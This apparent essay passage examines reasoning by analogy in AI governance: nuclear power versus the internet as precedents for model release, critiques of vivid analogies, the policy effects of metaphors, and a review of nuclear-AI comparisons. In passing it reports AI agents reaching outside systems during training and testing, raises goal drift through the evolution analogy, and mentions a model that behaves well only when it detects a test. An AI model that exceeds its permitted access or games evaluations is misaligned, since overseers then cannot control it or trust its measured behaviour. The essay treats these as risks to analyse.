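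According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Adrian Currie and Alison Wylie recommend combining moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence. Research on hallucinations may provide such evidence about rock art. In 1988 David Lewis-Williams and Thomas Dowson pointed out that the zigzags, grids and dots in European cave art resemble patterns that people report seeing in altered states of consciousness. Their argument assumes that human nervous systems have stayed much the same, and it would be unaffected if San traditions turned out to have changed completely. Critics object that people draw zigzags and grids for many other reasons, which weakens the evidence but leaves it independent of the comparison with the San.

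The history of electricity suggests that small AI accidents give warning of large ones. Incident reports could support this independently, and so could experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a system and see whether minor failures reveal it before a major one occurs. Another old technology with the same history would add less, because citing it again assumes that AI fails the way older technologies did. Wylie also describes how archaeologists get new evidence from old data by asking new questions of it. AI companies could do this with their logs by checking whether their worst incidents followed smaller ones that nobody investigated at the time.

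### May developers release AI before they understand its dangers?

Suppose a developer has a new model whose dangers nobody fully understands. A regulator who reasons from nuclear power would block its release until the developer had shown it was safe, while a programmer who reasons from the internet would release it, watch for faults and fix them.

The two precedents do not contradict each other. Botting discusses a form of argument from the philosopher Bruce Waller, in which two people agree about one case, identify the most plausible principle behind their view, and find that it covers another case too. Consistency then requires them to judge the new case the same way or reconsider the old one. Most people accept that a reactor needs a licence before it runs and that a word processor doesn't. A plausible principle behind both views is that the harder a failure is to undo, the more people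 should know before they risk it. The regulator and the programmer can both accept this principle and still disagree about how far people can undo AI's failures.

The conclusion depends on which of the conditions that made each past technology safer also hold for AI. Licensing made reactors safer because engineers could predict how they fail. Repairing software after it caused harm worked when people survived the harm and the fix reached the affected computers in time.

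| AI system | Can developers predict its failures? | Can they repair them in time? | Better precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model whose errors do limited harm | Partly | Usually | The internet |
| Published model with a dangerous ability | Partly | No | Nuclear power |
| Hosted agent that might do irreversible harm | Not reliably | No | Nuclear power |

For a hosted model whose errors do limited harm, the internet is the better precedent, because what protected people then also applies to AI. A developer could not meet a regulator's demand for complete understanding of the model before release, and some faults would appear only in use anyway.

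A published model with a dangerous ability, or an agent that might do irreversible harm, is a harder case because nobody can predict a failure or repair it. Refusing to license such a system still protects people, just as a reactor that never runs can't melt down. Nuclear power is therefore a good precedent for withholding these systems, but a poor one for expecting a licence to make them safe. Withholding a model doesn't remove every risk, since OpenAI's agents reached outside systems in 2026 during training and testing. People also lose whatever good the model would have done.

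Supporters of early release can object that a developer who releases nothing will never learn what goes wrong. Nuclear operators partly address this problem by starting a new reactor at very low power, measuring its behaviour and raising the power in steps. US regulators have sometimes limited a new plant to 5% of full power at first. The gradual release of a hosted model follows the same pattern, but it would not be enough for an agent that could do irreversible harm even in the hands of the first testers, and it does not help with published weights.

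### Should people stop using analogies about AI?

Some critics think that people should largely stop arguing about AI by analogy. They accept that a comparison can explain an idea or show that something is possible, but they object when people mistake a vivid comparison for a model of how AI works when nobody has stated one. For example, someone might compare developing AI to raising a chimpanzee, which is affectionate when young but may maul its owner as an adult. He could just as easily compare it to raising a golden retriever, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Unless he can say what makes AI more like the chimpanzee, the comparison only reflects what he already believed.

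More detailed comparisons can have the same problem. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people now use contraception, so perhaps an AI trained for one goal will end up pursuing another. Critics reply that modern people have learned all their lives from the world they live in, unlike ancient people moved to a new environment, so a child's learning may resemble AI training more closely than evolution does. People who dismiss the dangers of AI also choose convenient comparisons, such as saying it is just another appliance, like a toaster.

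Defenders of analogies reply that the critics have no better method. Nobody can observe AI systems that don't exist yet, and extending current trends also relies on a comparison, between the next few years and the last few. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't support the chimpanzee analogy. The critics want much the same thing as Bartha, who requires a prior association. Someone who uses the analogy as an argument has to explain what makes a chimpanzee attack, such as instincts that remain after a gentle upbringing, and why training would leave something similar in an AI. Researchers can then investigate the claim about training directly, and the analogy is no longer needed. The critics' objection is much weaker against someone who can explain how licensing or fuses reduced harm, because that explanation is a model others can test.

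### How metaphors influence policy

A comparison can affect policy even when it is a bad argument. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI finds that metaphors influence which technologies people develop, how researchers study the effects, which problems politicians notice, which remedies they consider and how courts apply the law. In the early 1950s, for example, Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers turned away from trying to build thinking machines. In the United States, military leaders described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported creating a separate Cyber Command.

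People suing the makers of AI image generators have called these systems collage tools that contain compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others say a generator is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that suggests training it does not infringe copyright.

We can't separate the effect of a metaphor from other causes in historical cases like these. The United States might have created a Cyber Command whatever its generals had called the internet. An experiment can isolate the metaphor. In one from 2011, which Maas cites, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave nearly 500 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Every student saw the same statistics, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. About three-quarters of those who read about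 a beast proposed tougher policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus.

The metaphor shifted opinion, but most students in both groups favoured law enforcement. The effect may also be fragile. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version of the report without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors made no difference. Neither study concerned AI. If the effect is real, it is worrying because the words "beast" and "virus" contain no information about what causes crime.

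Courts have a special reason to rely on analogies. Judges follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict how they will rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be the most promising defence of reasoning by analogy. The defence works because judges can choose to treat similar cases alike. A regulator can also choose to treat AI like a reactor, but that choice won't make AI fail in the same ways as a reactor.

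### Are the comparisons evidence or aids to thought?

Hatz's review offers the best-developed defence of loose comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and sorted the 43 she selected into four groups: the early development of a technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She finds that these works take concepts, warnings and policy ideas from nuclear history, and that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

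Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, one of the works she reviews, examines American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Complex technologies were harder to share than simple ones because they required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, as each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments that want to exchange AI safety methods can ask which of their methods carry that risk. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is a policy proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out.

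Differences between the things being compared can also be useful. When biologists borrowed the idea of noise from engineering, they found that cells sometimes use random variation that an engineer would try to remove, and they changed the concept to fit. Hatz similarly argues that, in policy, it is useful to learn that a nuclear measure would fail for AI.

These comparisons need little defence as aids to thought. Ding's question is worth asking even if cooperation on AI turns out differently from cooperation on reactors. But the resemblance between "Chips for Peace" and "Atoms for Peace" is not evidence that restricting chips would work. Warnings need more support than concepts or policy ideas because they predict that something will go wrong. For example, Boudreaux uses the Baruch Plan to warn about AI agreements that preserve one country's lead, and the strength of that analogy depends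 on whether the cause that defeated the plan is present again.

Hatz's review was not designed to test whether nuclear comparisons lead people to true conclusions. She included only works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, so their authors were likely to find the comparison useful. She also reports Ord's caution that we can never learn from history what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe's cautions that it offers only a single case and that the record may be biased. The 43 works are also not 43 independent pieces of evidence, because some of them draw on the same events. Three of them examine the years before the first atomic test, and they differ about secrecy. The researcher Katja Grace concluded that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success when he urged colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Ord is more sceptical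 that secrecy works, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that it can itself do harm.

Even as an aid to thought, a comparison can mislead people by determining what they measure. The historian Nancy Stepan warned that scientists may collect data that fit a misleading analogy, and the data then appear to confirm it. A government that thinks of AI as uranium may count chips but keep no record of stolen model weights. One that thinks of AI as electricity may count accidents but overlook a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Using several comparisons that overlook different things reduces this danger, especially if people write down in advance what they would expect to see if each comparison were wrong.
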